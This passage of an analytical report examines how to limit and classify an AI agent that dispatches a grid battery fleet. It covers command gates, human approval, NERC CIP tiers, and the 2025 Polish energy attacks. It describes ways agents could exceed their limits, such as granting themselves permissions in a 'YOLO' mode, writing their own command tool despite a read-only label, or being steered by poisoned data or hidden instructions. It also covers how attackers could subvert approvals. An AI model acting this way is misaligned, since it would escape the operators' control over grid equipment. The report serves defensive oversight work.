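The natural place to run the fleet gate is the service company's office, since no single site has data on the whole fleet, but an attacker who takes over that office might control both the agent and the gate. A simple fallback is to give each site's own gate a fixed share of the total. With 20 sites, each would get 2.5 MW per round, and the fleet couldn't exceed 50 MW even if the central gate failed or an attacker controlled it. The sites would lose flexibility, because one site could no longer use another's unused share. The company could keep the 8 MW limits for normal operation and have each site switch to 2.5 MW when it can't verify the central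 gate's approval.

By capping the worst the agent can do, a fleet limit may also affect how the grid rules should classify it.

### Which commands need a person

CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of OT when no human is in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also come close to prohibiting LLMs from making safety decisions. Applied to permissions, this means the agent should not be able to reach protection settings, alarm thresholds or the command that resets equipment after a trip.

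Operators have also argued for removing people from routine approvals. Operators at Google told Gamble and Gao that carrying out the advisory system's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. One of them, Dan Fuenffinger, said that automation allowed "more granular actions at greater frequency", DataCentreNews UK reported. These comments date from 2018 and come from a company promoting its own system. They also concern cooling, where temperatures usually change slowly enough for staff to step in.

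Still, approving every command would be a heavy workload for an operator. The battery agent sends four commands a minute, or 1,920 in an eight-hour shift. With 15 seconds for each, she can read the number and click, but she can't check the charge level, the weather and the price. After an hour or two she would probably approve everything, and the company would have slowed down its batteries for very little added safety.

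It makes more sense to have people approve the limits and the exceptions:

| Command | Who decides |
|---|---|
| A setpoint within every limit | The gate alone |
| A setpoint outside a normal limit but within the equipment's rating | An operator, for that command only |
| A wider limit or an additional device | An engineer, through the plant's usual change process |
| Opening a breaker or stopping a site | An operator, using her own login |
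| Protection settings, alarm thresholds and trip resets | Authorised staff only; the agent has no path to them |

If one command in 100 falls outside a normal limit, the operator gets about 19 requests a shift, or one every 25 minutes. Shi and colleagues found that 6% of policy updates needed approval in their office tests. If 6% of setpoints did, the operator would get about 115 requests a shift, or one every four minutes. These are averages, and during a heatwave all 20 sites might need exceptions at once, so the operator would again be clicking through a queue.

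Some engineers would object that this leaves nearly all setpoints without human review, which is the kind of active control the agencies want to limit. How much that matters depends on what can go wrong between reviews. The fleet limit allows a change of at most 50 MW in each five-minute round, which can add up to 150 MW if someone reviews the fleet every 15 minutes and 600 MW if someone reviews it every hour. An owner who can't accept a 600 MW change has to tighten the limit or review the fleet more often, and shouldn't let the agent act alone if neither is possible.

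When an exceptional command needs an operator's approval, the approval is useful only if she could reasonably have refused. She needs to see the exact command next to readings taken directly from the plant, because a summary written by the agent will repeat any mistake the agent has made. She also needs enough time to decide, and if she doesn't answer, the gate should not send the command.

The approval then has to apply to that command alone. In one of the excavator tests, the attacker used an approval for one dumping area to submit a different motion, which the contract would have allowed on its own. The simpler gates accepted the switch, but the full gate refused it because the permit was tied to the original motion.

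Software can also undermine approval by making it too convenient. AC4A has four modes for handling a refused call. In "Ask" the agent requests the missing permission, and in "Skip" it looks for a way around the restricted resource or asks how to proceed. In "Infer" an LLM drafts the permission and the user confirms it. In "YOLO" the system grants itself whatever it needs, which Sharma and Grossman describe as not secure at all. Only "Ask" and "Skip" would suit a plant. A person still approves the permission in "Infer", but they are reviewing text from a model that an attacker may have manipulated.

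The perfect score for human review in the Progent tests warrants some caution for the same reason. Someone reviewing policies in an experiment is looking for attacks, while an operator at 3 a.m. has other alarms to handle and has seen the agent get it right hundreds of times. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI can miss what the AI misses and lose the skill to run equipment without it.

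An owner can test whether operators are approving requests without checking them by occasionally inserting a request with a known error, such as a discharge order for a site under maintenance. The gate discards this test request whatever the operator decides. If operators approve eight out of ten of these requests, the owner should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and set the limits as though the agent were acting alone.

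## How current rules rank systems by the damage they could do

An owner sets the limits in its own command gate, but it must also meet the duties in the grid rules. These rules, the CIP standards, rank computer systems as high, medium or low impact according to the harm that would follow if the system failed or someone misused it. Systems that could do more harm carry more duties.

### The tiers of CIP-002

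NERC's CIP-002 standard defines the tiers. Under the newest version, *CIP-002-8*, a company identifies the BES Cyber Systems at each of its physical assets, such as control centres, substations and power plants, and compares them with a list of criteria. It must review the result at least every 15 calendar months, and a senior manager or a delegate must approve it.

The company assigns tiers to computer systems, so operators and AI agents have no tier, though the computer an agent runs on may have one.

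| Tier | Which systems | Main thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| High | Systems at the most important control centres | 3,000 MW of generation for a balancing authority, which matches supply to demand in its area; for a company that runs power plants, control of at least one plant of special importance |
| Medium | Systems at large plants, major substations and mid-sized control centres | 1,500 MW at one plant; 1,500 MW run from one control centre; transmission at 500 kilovolts or more; automatic disconnection of 300 MW or more of customers' demand |
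| Low | All other BES Cyber Systems | None |

The generation thresholds count only megawatts within a single Interconnection, one of North America's separately synchronised grids. Texas has its own, for example.

At a large plant, the medium tier covers only shared systems that could affect at least 1,500 MW of generation within 15 minutes. A controller for a single 400 MW unit therefore stays in the low tier, even if the whole plant can produce 2,000 MW.

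### The 15-minute test

A BES Cyber System consists of one or more BES Cyber Assets. A programmable device is a BES Cyber Asset if its failure, malfunction or takeover would harm grid equipment within 15 minutes, and losing that equipment would affect the reliable operation of the grid (NERC's 2020 glossary, quoted in FERC, 2026). Owners must ignore redundancy when applying this definition, so having a backup does not exempt a device.

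The 15 minutes start when the device fails to act or acts wrongly. An intruder may have spent months in the network before that.

At the battery company, a site controller easily meets the time limit, since a wrong setpoint changes the inverters' output almost at once. The archive of past readings probably doesn't, because a site could run for hours without it. The computer running the agent meets the limit if the agent can send setpoints on its own. If the agent only advises, Alrich's view is that it cannot affect the grid in that time. This is reasonable if the operator checks the advice, but much less so if she follows it within seconds.

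The test is based on the worst a device could do in 15 minutes. The computer controlling the batteries would count because it could switch every site from discharging to charging in one round. Emptying the batteries at noon might not meet the time limit on its own, because it may cause no trouble until the evening.

### How duties grow with the tier

For low-impact systems, an owner's main duty is to write and carry out a security plan under CIP-003. *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up* (Sopata, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a workshop for grid companies, lists the six subjects the plan must cover: staff awareness, physical security, electronic access, incident response, portable devices and media, and vendors' remote access. The plan currently has to limit electronic access to traffic the owner considers necessary.

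Most of the other standards apply only to medium- and high-impact systems. They include CIP-004, which requires staff vetting, and CIP-005, which sets rules for interactive remote access. Owners of these systems must also control changes to them, prepare recovery plans and manage risks from suppliers. High-impact systems have some further requirements.

FERC's paperwork estimates give a rough idea of the difference. It expects 1,579 companies to spend an average of about 244 hours a year documenting their compliance with CIP-003. Only 400 have to document compliance with the main group of other standards, which takes them about 600 hours each. Rules on supply chains and network monitoring add about 370 hours for companies in that group. These figures exclude the cost of security equipment.

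Owners have to list the sites that contain low-impact systems, but not the individual systems. Sopata and colleagues recommend listing the systems anyway if an owner protects only them rather than the whole site. Without that list, the owner might have no inventory showing which controllers an agent can reach.

### The new definition of a control centre

A battery site on its own is small, so the fleet's classification depends largely on whether the service company has a control centre. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) approved a new definition of that term in March 2026. The full wording is in the final draft, NERC's *CIP-002-8* (2024), and there are two ways to meet it:

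- Facilities count if they host operating personnel who monitor and control the grid in real time, performing the reliability tasks of certain kinds of company. One kind is a generator operator with generation at two or more locations. Associated data centres count as part of the control centre.
- A transmission owner's facilities count if they can control transmission equipment at two or more locations in real time using SCADA.

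The second route is the main change. Companies had disagreed about whether "control" meant the authority to operate equipment or the technical ability to do so. For transmission owners, the technical ability is now enough.

For generator operators, the definition still refers to facilities "hosting operating personnel". If the battery company has operators on shift, its control room qualifies, and the agent's server can count as part of an associated data centre. If the company removed the operators and left the agent in charge, it could argue that it no longer had a control centre. That would be odd, since the same equipment would still control the same 1,600 MW. The drafters were trying to settle a question about transmission owners, so they may not have considered this case.

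The definition and CIP-002-8 cannot take effect before CIP-002-7, which takes effect on 1 July 2028 according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). Until then, an older version of CIP-002 applies. Later revisions mostly concern virtual machines and transmission control centres, so the battery company should get much the same answer today.

### Classifying the battery fleet

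Suppose all 20 sites are in one Interconnection and connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more, the general threshold for the BES. Suppose also that the service company is the registered generator operator for all of them and has people in its control room.

Each site can deliver 80 MW, about 5% of the 1,500 MW threshold for a single plant. Its systems are therefore low impact, unless grid planners have identified the site as critical for some other reason. (The jump host and multi-factor authentication discussed earlier would not be mandatory for access to such a site.)

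The control room is a different matter. It runs all 1,600 MW, which is above the 1,500 MW threshold for a generator operator's control centre, so its systems are medium impact. Small changes to the fleet can change this result:

| Fleet | Most generation in one Interconnection | Control room's tier |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sites in one Interconnection | 1,600 MW | Medium |
| 19 sites in one Interconnection | 1,520 MW | Medium |
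| 18 sites in one Interconnection | 1,440 MW | Low |
| 12 sites in one Interconnection and 8 in another | 960 MW | Low |
| 20 sites, one of which planners designate as necessary to avoid an adverse effect on reliability | 1,600 MW | High |

In the last row, a single designation moves that site's systems to medium and the whole control room to high.

The agent's server is now rated medium impact, while the controllers it commands are rated low. The stricter rules therefore control access to the agent more than the agent's access to those controllers. An engineer who logs in from home to edit the agent's instructions would have to be vetted, use multi-factor authentication and connect through a jump host. These requirements do not cover a model on a supplier's computers, where staff outside the company could change the agent's behaviour.

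The tier does not depend on the command gate. A fleet limit of 50 MW per five minutes would greatly reduce what the agent could do, but NERC's criterion is based on the sites' highest rated output over the previous 12 months. The criterion also leaves out charging, so ten sites with a total output of 800 MW would be well under the threshold, even though switching them from full discharge to full charge would shift the grid's balance by 1,600 MW.

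Contracts can also affect the ranking. If each site's owner remained its generator operator, each would have only 80 MW at one location, and the service company might count as a vendor to 20 low-impact owners. The wording is unclear on whether their megawatts should be added together, even though the agent and its commands would be the same.

Coverage can also depend on connection voltage. An 80 MW battery connected at 69 kilovolts would generally fall outside the BES, and for generator operators, CIP-002-8 covers only BES facilities. NERC now registers many such sites as "Category 2" resources, a class that starts at 20 megavolt-amperes of capacity and 60 kilovolts. *CIP Roadmap*, a Texas RE article, reports that NERC groups them with low-impact systems as a growing part of what the grid depends on. Sopata and colleagues noted in August 2025 that some of the standards for this class were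 still in development.

A company that expands from 18 sites to 19 moves its control room from the low tier to the medium tier. The August draft of NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) treats a company's own expansion as a planned change, so the stricter duties apply as soon as the company updates its classification. If the tier rises because of an unplanned change, such as someone else's new transmission line, the company has 12 months to comply, or 24 if this is its first system above the low tier.

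### Order 918: many low-impact systems at once

Most BES Cyber Systems are low impact, and an attacker may be able to reach many of them at once. Fifty separately owned 80 MW batteries would total 4,000 MW, yet every site could remain in the low tier. In *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), issued on 19 March, FERC accepted that a coordinated attack on such systems could do much more harm than their individual ratings suggest.

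CIP-003-11 keeps the three tiers but adds duties for owners of low-impact systems. An owner must authenticate each user before letting them into a network that contains these systems, and must protect users' login information in transit to the site or the authentication system. The owner must also detect known or suspected malicious communications, both inbound and outbound, whether or not a vendor is involved. The duties on vendors' access come from earlier versions, including CIP-003-9.

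The word "user" could matter a great deal for AI agents. Folkerth (2026) notes in *The Lighthouse* that the standard does not define it, so it could mean one person, an operations centre, agentic AI or any automated system. If it includes AI agents, the battery agent would have to authenticate at every low-impact site, even though its access may not count as interactive remote access under the stricter rules for higher tiers. Folkerth advises grid companies for ReliabilityFirst, and his articles are not binding interpretations. But his reading fits the standard's aim of keeping out anyone or anything that has not proved its identity.

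Two members of the public said the standard did not go far enough. Tammer Haddad called it a "detection-only approach" and argued that attackers can stay in a network and move to other systems if nobody has to respond. He cited Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, and the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. He wanted FERC to send the standard back to NERC to add response requirements, shared regional security centres and help for small utilities. Michael Ravnitzky asked for mandatory response times and for network segmentation or equivalent controls, among other additions.

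FERC acknowledged that the standard has no explicit duty to respond or repair, except when a system disruption occurs, but declined to add one. It said that NERC had reasonably chosen to concentrate on access, authentication and detection, and was already working on better guidance for incident response. FERC encouraged NERC to include response times in that work. It also noted that owners of low-impact systems must already have plans for identifying, classifying and responding to incidents.

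Folkerth goes a little further and sees an implied duty to activate the incident plan when an owner detects suspicious communications, but the owner has no deadline. If an alert arrives at midnight and someone reads it at 8 a.m., the battery agent will have sent each site 96 more setpoints. Haddad's objection is therefore a good one for fast automated attacks. FERC's answer makes more sense for slow intrusions, where detection can give the owner days to act, and as a first step for small companies with little security staff. FERC counts 406 small entities among the 1,673 the standard affects, and estimates that each will spend about $34,000 on it, including paperwork over three years.

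The order took effect on 26 May 2026, but owners do not have to meet the new duties until 1 July 2029, according to Folkerth. A company that connects an agent to a low-impact site in October 2026 therefore has more than two and a half years before the rule on authenticating users applies.

### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a manufacturer and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. This is the clearest recent case of an attack on many small energy sites at once. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, explains how the attackers damaged equipment at the substations that connected the farms to the grid.

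Every farm had a firewall that also served as its remote-access gateway. The login page was open to the internet and required no second factor. The investigators could not recover complete logs, but they note that companies in the industry often use the same accounts and passwords at several sites. If these farms did, one stolen password could have given access to many of them.

Once inside, the attackers used default passwords on many of the devices. They loaded corrupted firmware onto one make of remote terminal unit, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted the files on another. They also reset the devices that linked the sites' serial equipment to the network and gave them unreachable addresses, which slowed recovery. At least some of this was automated, with devices failing in order of their network addresses.

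The farms lost contact with their distribution system operators, the companies that run the local grids, but kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers' access could have let them disrupt generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time. The attack shows that someone can reach dozens of small sites on the same day. It is weaker evidence that doing so would bring down a grid, although the result might have been different with more sites or a grid under more strain.

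A second report made the small sites look more dangerous. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that a smaller heat and power plant had also come under attack that day. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the route, which began at a wind farm:

1. The attacker got into the wind farm's firewall and from there reached a cellular router.
2. The router gave access to a private mobile network that the distribution operator used to communicate with energy sites.
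3. A configuration error let devices on that network connect to one another, so the attacker could search it for other targets.
4. The attacker found a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its default password, and used it to enter the plant's OT network.
5. After about a week of exploring, the attacker stopped several controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system.

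The plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Its operators restored it quickly, and no customer lost heat or power. They first blamed the stoppage on contractors working there, and only further investigation revealed the attack. A ranking based on the wind farm's output would have missed this danger, because the attack depended on the farm's network connection rather than on how much power it produced.

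The CIP standards do not apply in Poland, but the attack there is a useful test of Order 918. User authentication alone might not have stopped it, since the farms' gateways already required a login. CIP-003-11 does not specify a second factor, and Folkerth's broad reading of "user" would allow a group to count as a user. Protecting credentials in transit would also have done little if, as CERT Polska thinks likely, the attackers obtained them through their control of the firewall.

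Detection looks more promising. The attackers changed settings on some operator computers on 8 December, three weeks before the destruction. On 25 December they scanned networks and tried to log in at every farm that used a particular make of controller. An owner who noticed either step would have had at least four days to disconnect the site but, as Haddad pointed out, an alert helps only if someone acts on it.

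CERT Polska links the attackers' infrastructure to a group called Static Tundra. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this group appears to be connected to Russia's security service, the FSB, and that the security firms ESET and Dragos attributed the activity differently. Neither CERT Polska report describes an AI agent taking part, though the team thinks a language model probably wrote most of one data-wiping script.

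### Rankings by attacker, process and purpose

Other rules that could apply to the same battery fleet rank different things:

| Rule | What it ranks | Basis for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Computer systems | Harm to the North American grid if a system fails or someone misuses it |
| IEC 62443 security levels | The protection of zones, conduits and products | How capable an attacker they should withstand |
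| EU electricity network code | Companies, through their business processes | The effect of a cyberattack on cross-border electricity flows |
| EU AI Act | AI systems | The purpose of the system and the risk to people's health, safety and rights |

The IEC 62443 series has four main security levels. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks that use simple methods, few resources and general skills. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and specific knowledge of industrial systems, and Level 4 covers those who also have extensive resources and high motivation. The owner sets a target level for each zone after assessing the risk, then compares it with the level the installed protection achieves.

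An 80 MW site could therefore be low impact under CIP-002 and still have a target of Level 3. That target would be sensible for a wind or battery site after the Polish attack, because its owner can no longer assume that skilled attackers will ignore small installations. The two ratings are compatible because the CIP-002 rating reflects how much the grid would suffer, while the target level reflects how strong an attack the site should resist.

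The EU network code on cybersecurity, adopted in 2024, is closer to CIP-002 because it starts from how badly a cyberattack on a business process could affect electricity flows between countries, which it measures with an index. Authorities identify companies as high-impact or critical-impact when their processes exceed the index threshold for that category. High-impact companies need minimum security controls, and critical-impact companies need more advanced ones for their most important processes.

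If the battery fleet were in Europe, the process to examine would be dispatch, the decisions about when each of the 20 sites charges and discharges. This suits a shared agent better than rating each site separately, because the agent makes those decisions for the whole fleet. But the code focuses on cross-border effects, so a failure that blacked out one town might score very low on its index.

The EU AI Act is the only one of these rules written specifically for AI. Its high-risk class includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical infrastructure, such as the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records, and design for logging and human oversight. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports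 that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028.

Whether the battery agent belongs in the high-risk class depends on what "safety component" means. The Act's recitals describe safety components as those that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. An agent that chooses setpoints to earn money from power prices does not obviously fit this description, even if it controls 1,600 MW. Its owner could reasonably argue that the battery management system and protective relays provide the safety functions. A small AI system that detects overheating cells and disconnects them would be a much stronger candidate for the high-risk class, even at a single 80 MW site.

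## Applying impact tiers to agents whose behaviour is not fixed

CIP-002 assigns tiers to computer systems, and its criteria are the same whether a person, a fixed program or an AI agent sends the commands. An owner who connects an agent to the battery fleet could apply the existing tiers unchanged. The argument for doing so is reasonable but has a few gaps.

### The case for leaving the tiers alone

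The argument has three steps:

1. The harm an agent can do depends on the equipment it can operate.
2. The tiers already rank the systems that control that equipment.
3. An agent should therefore inherit the tier of whatever it touches.

With impact tiers, the owner doesn't have to predict the agent's behaviour, because a breaker that opens at the wrong moment does the same damage whoever opened it. The tier stays the same when the supplier replaces the model. Vendors also can't get lighter rules by arguing that their agent is well behaved.

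The harm from a single command depends on the equipment, but when one agent makes the same mistake at all 20 sites, the harm also depends on how the commands combine.

Impact tiers can still be applied to agents that behave unpredictably, because the tiers rank how bad a failure could be, not how likely it is. An agent that fails once a decade belongs in the same tier as one that fails every hour if both can reach the same equipment. However, the duties attached to each tier can be wrong for an agent, because they are meant to make failures rarer among people and ordinary programs. A criminal record check, for example, can help an employer assess an engineer but not a language model.

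The existing ranking also leaves most of the OT behind generation, transmission and balancing outside the medium and high tiers, according to NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026). NERC vice president Soo Jin Kim described this as a security risk in remarks reported by the American Public Power Association. An agent that is given the same tier as this equipment will usually be low impact or have no tier.

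How the tiers combine also matters. The battery agent would inherit a low tier from its sites and a medium tier only from the control room that runs them all. Without that shared control room, it might be rated low impact at each of the 20 sites separately.

The conclusion depends on what "touches" means. It is unclear whether an agent touches a battery if it only gives advice about the battery, if another copy of the agent controls the battery, or if an engineer will give the agent control next month.

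### Advice that operators nearly always take

Alrich would not apply the CIP rules to an agent that only advises, because a person takes the action. In his Energy Central post, he makes one exception, for people who believe in AI so strongly that they do whatever it tells them. He says that employing such people would point to a much bigger problem in the industry.

The definition of a BES Cyber Asset has no exception for harm that occurs when a person acts on the asset's output. If the agent wrongly recommends discharging all 20 batteries and the operator does so a minute later, the harm occurs well within the 15-minute limit.

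The less an operator adds to an agent's advice, the more the agent is in effect choosing the command. An agent can give her the exact setpoint for each site, whereas a weather forecast leaves her to work out what to do. This difference is a response to an objection Alrich could raise, that the same argument would classify the weather service as a grid control system because forecasts, like phone calls from neighbouring utilities, also lead operators to act within minutes.

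An operator can also accept nearly every suggestion and still be reviewing them carefully. Suppose the agent makes one suggestion per site per hour, or 480 a day, and operators accept 98% of them, refusing about ten. Suppose also that 2% of the suggestions, about ten, are bad. At the same acceptance rate, the review could be perfect because operators refuse exactly the bad suggestions, or they could refuse ten at random and let about nine bad ones take effect every day.

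The more useful measure is the catch rate, the share of bad suggestions that operators refuse. If the agent makes *n* suggestions a day, a fraction *p* of them are bad and operators catch a fraction *d* of those, then the number of bad commands a day is

*n* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

When *d* is close to zero, an advising agent is as dangerous as one acting alone with the same reach. An owner can estimate *d* by planting known errors among the agent's suggestions, as in the approval tests described earlier.

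There is little direct evidence of how high *d* is in control rooms. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), part of the US Department of Energy, warns that plausible but incorrect recommendations could lead to decisions that destabilise the grid. This warning and CISA's warning about over-reliance are both expert opinion, and neither includes a value of *d* that an owner could use for its own operators.

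Alrich set out four conditions for genuine advice in his earlier post on critical infrastructure:

- The AI never makes an operational decision itself.
- It doesn't take over if the person fails to decide in time.
- It doesn't object if the person decides to do nothing.
- Company policy doesn't force the person to accept its recommendation.

These are good conditions, and the ban on a time limit is especially useful because some products might otherwise treat silence as consent. They leave the operator free to refuse, but they don't ensure that she has enough time or information to know when she should. During a fault, conditions on the grid can require a quick decision even if the software sets no time limit.

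The exemption is therefore reasonable for an agent whose operators have time to check its advice, can see readings that don't come from it, and catch most planted errors. Without those conditions, the owner should classify the agent as though it sent the commands itself.

### One model in two control rooms

Suppose the service company divides its fleet into east and west. Each half has ten sites, a control room with its own operators and its own copy of the agent. Each control room now runs 800 MW, little more than half the 1,500 MW threshold, so both are low impact. (Putting two servers in one control room would not have this effect, because the threshold covers everything the control centre runs.)

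The company may have good reasons for the split, since a fire in one building would no longer stop the whole fleet. But both copies use the same model, instructions and price feed, so if the model misreads an unusual price, both halves of the fleet may discharge at once.

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that one copy sends a bad round of setpoints, and let *β* be the share of its bad rounds that come from a cause affecting both copies. The chance that both fail in the same round is then

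*βp* + (1 − *β*)²*p*²

Each copy sends 105,120 rounds a year. If one round in 10,000 is bad, the results are as follows:

| Share of failures with a common cause (*β*) | How often both copies fail in the same round |
|---|---|
| 0 | Once in about 950 years |
| 1% | Once in about 9 years |
| 10% | About once a year |
| 50% | About 5 times a year |
| 100% | About 10 times a year |

Even if only 1% of failures have a common cause, both copies will fail together about 100 times more often than if their failures were independent. The owner is unlikely to know the true percentage. Random sampling in the model makes some errors independent, but a bad price feed, a hidden instruction in a manual that both copies read, or a faulty update could affect both.

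The two halves could use different models, or a conventional control system could be kept running as a backup. Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool* suggests both as ways to avoid a single point of failure. Different models would still fail together if they relied on the same wrong price, so the halves also need separate data. Updating one copy two weeks before the other would also help, as long as someone examined the first copy's commands in the meantime.

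For classification, the company should count the two copies as one agent controlling 1,600 MW. FERC already applied similar reasoning to coordinated attacks in Order 918, and a shared fault could affect both copies at once without an attacker.

Deciding where the counting should stop is harder. If a supplier sells the same agent to 50 companies, adding up every megawatt the agent controls could put the owner of two small batteries in the top tier because of the supplier's other customers. That owner could not check or reduce the total.

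NERC's concept of "coordination or aggregation potential" could help. When its staff ranked security risks for the roadmap, they scored each one from 1 to 5 on this potential, taking account of technology, cloud services and suppliers that several companies share. A 5 meant that an attack could plausibly disrupt many companies or regions at once. NERC used the score to compare risks and did not make it part of the tiers. Each owner could add up its own copies, while NERC could track models that many owners use.

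### A read-only agent that gains a write tool

Suppose the battery agent starts in January as an assistant on the business network, where it reads alarms and drafts reports. In June, an engineer tired of retyping its suggestions gives it a tool that writes setpoints. This takes one new entry in a settings file and a credential. The agent has the same name, server and model, but it can now move 1,600 MW.

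If the company did its last CIP-002 review in December, the 15-month cycle would let it wait until the March after the agent gained the tool, nine months later. The company should update its classification sooner, but someone first has to recognise that an edit to a settings file has changed what the server can do.

The CIP duty to control changes applies only to servers in the medium and high tiers, so it doesn't require anyone to review the edit that would move the agent's server into one of them.

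An agent labelled read-only may also have been able to send commands from the start. The label sometimes describes only the tools an engineer has given the agent, while its account has wider permissions. If the account can change setpoints and the agent can run its own code, the agent can write a tool to change them. A one-way link out of the plant, or an account that the SCADA server limits to reading, is much better evidence than the list of tools that the agent cannot send commands.

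Even then, the agent's output may reach the equipment through another program. If the agent writes a price forecast to a file every hour and a conventional scheduler uses that file to control the batteries, the agent influences 1,600 MW with no command tool and no operator involved. Its owner has to trace where its output goes as well as which systems it can log in to.

### Classifying by intended use

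An owner needs some fact about the agent on which to base its tier. The easiest to establish is its job. INL's COGNITO framework, which helps grid companies decide whether they are ready for AI, takes this approach. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, give each use of AI one of four levels, from Low to Highest, according to what would happen if the AI failed or gave wrong output. Four of the entries in their catalogue are relevant to the battery agent:

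| Use | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the grid and distributed energy resources | Low | Other alarms and people provide a check |
| Energy trading and bidding | Moderate | Bad bids lose money, but separate systems run the equipment |
| Dispatching storage and other distributed energy resources | High | Bad dispatch can upset voltage, frequency and line loading |
| Fully autonomous control | Highest | Critical actions take effect without human approval |

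The battery agent monitors, trades and dispatches. Trading is rated only Moderate because something else controls the equipment. Here the agent controls the battery itself, so High is the best match. It is less clear whether acting autonomously should move the agent up to Highest, because Jones and colleagues describe that tier as real-time control within milliseconds to seconds, and the battery agent acts every five minutes.

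The catalogue also conflicts with the exemption for advice. Its entry for fully autonomous control includes LLMs that recommend actions to control-room operators during complex events. That places such advice among the most dangerous uses of AI, while Alrich would leave it outside the CIP rules. However, the catalogue bases the rating on the lack of human approval, which doesn't apply to advice, so the entry is weak support for either position.

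A separate worksheet scores the possible harm from 0 to 5 in nine categories, including safety, loss of service, damage to equipment, cost and reputation. A total of 0 to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium and 31 to 45 is high. A system that could cause a disaster can therefore be rated low risk. For example, an AI system that scores 5 each for safety, loss of service and length of outage, and 0 for everything else, has a total of only 15. To be rated high risk, a system must score above 0 in at least seven categories.

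This matters because the workbook requires deeper analysis only for medium and high risks. The worksheet has a space for the catalogue's level, so a careful team would probably notice the conflict. A better rule would make any system that scores 5 for safety high risk, whatever its total.

An impact level based on intended use can be set before the agent first runs, and a small utility can look it up without hiring specialists. However, an agent can act outside its intended use, and the level doesn't reflect how much access the agent has. COGNITO's risk analysis has checkboxes for "excessive agency" (an AI making decisions beyond its intended scope) and over-reliance by operators, but ticking them doesn't change the level.

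COGNITO assesses how serious a failure would be for each use, but leaves companies to decide which controls are needed. Idaho National Laboratory describes the controls in the online tool as guidance, unless a regulator requires them. The levels build on *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, in which Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) suggest that high-consequence actions, such as autonomous protection, may need a fallback and manual operation, while customer energy reports can tolerate more automation. They also say that the electricity sector has no widespread regulation of AI and that standards won't keep pace with its adoption.

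Another scheme from Idaho National Laboratory (INL) is less useful here because it doesn't rank software by the harm it could do. INL's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* labels grid software as Traditional, Emerging, Hybrid or Native, depending on whether and how it includes AI. A forecasting tool with built-in AI is Native even if it can't send a command, while a control system that uses an outside AI platform to run batteries is Hybrid. The labels can help a buyer find the AI in a product.

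### Classifying by behaviour, reach or limits

An owner could instead classify the agent by its observed behaviour, for instance by the largest swing it caused in its first 90 days. This evidence is specific to the agent and can reveal that it has drifted from its intended job. But it has the same limits as testing, since behaviour during a quiet spring is weak evidence of behaviour in a summer emergency, and a model update makes the record much less relevant. Observed behaviour can therefore justify raising the agent's tier, but it is a poor reason to lower it.

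The actions an agent can take are a firmer basis for assigning its impact tier than its expected behaviour. The owner lists these actions and assesses how much harm the worst combination could do. This assessment doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, so it covers both hijacked and mistaken agents. It also covers assistants that are supposed to be read-only but whose accounts have write access.

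The main objection is that this may put nearly every agent in the top tier. Many plants have shared accounts and widely connected gateways, like the gateway in the Booz Allen test. An alarm assistant that used such a gateway's login would rank alongside an agent that runs the plant. If 28 of an owner's 30 agents are in the top tier, the tier no longer helps the owner decide which to examine first. This might also encourage the owner to stop classifying systems as agents.

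That result may still be accurate. An alarm assistant that can stop a turbine is a serious risk, and the easiest way to lower its tier is to remove access it doesn't need. This works less well for the battery agent, which needs all 20 setpoints to do its job. Even with no unnecessary permissions, it can swing power by 3,200 MW, from full discharge to full charge.

A tier based on the worst outcome the command gate allows would account for the owner's limits. With the 50 MW fleet limit described earlier, the agent can change output by 150 MW in 15 minutes. Assigning tiers this way gives owners a reason to build good gates and distinguishes between agents that can reach the same equipment but have very different limits.

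But it relies heavily on the gate. If the gate fails or the agent bypasses it, the worst outcome goes back to 3,200 MW in a single round. The owner also sets the limits and so, in effect, chooses the tier. A 15-minute measure also misses slower harm, such as emptying the batteries by noon.

| Basis | Result for the battery agent | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | High, in COGNITO's catalogue | A new job |
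| Observed behaviour | The worst swing so far | A new incident or a new model |
| Reachable actions | 3,200 MW in one round | New credentials or network paths |
| Worst outcome after the gate | 150 MW in 15 minutes | An edit to the limits or a fault in the gate |

The last two rows work best together. The owner can use the 150 MW figure to decide how closely to supervise the agent, and protect the gate as a system that prevents the agent from causing a 3,200 MW swing. Lighter requirements may then apply to the agent but not to the gate, because the arrangement depends on the gate.

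### What NERC's roadmap says about AI

NERC has not chosen any of these bases for AI agents. According to Buchanan's slides, NERC's objective for the roadmap included AI among the developments to compare with the CIP standards. But the roadmap's risk list includes AI as a target that attackers could compromise by poisoning its training data.

In NERC's example, an autonomous voltage-monitoring system has been trained on a poisoned dataset. It makes the tap changers on several transformers, which adjust their voltage, swing back and forth, and customers lose power. The example shows that NERC staff have considered AI that acts directly on grid equipment. But an agent could cause the same oscillation through an ordinary mistake, and the roadmap's list of risks does not include that.

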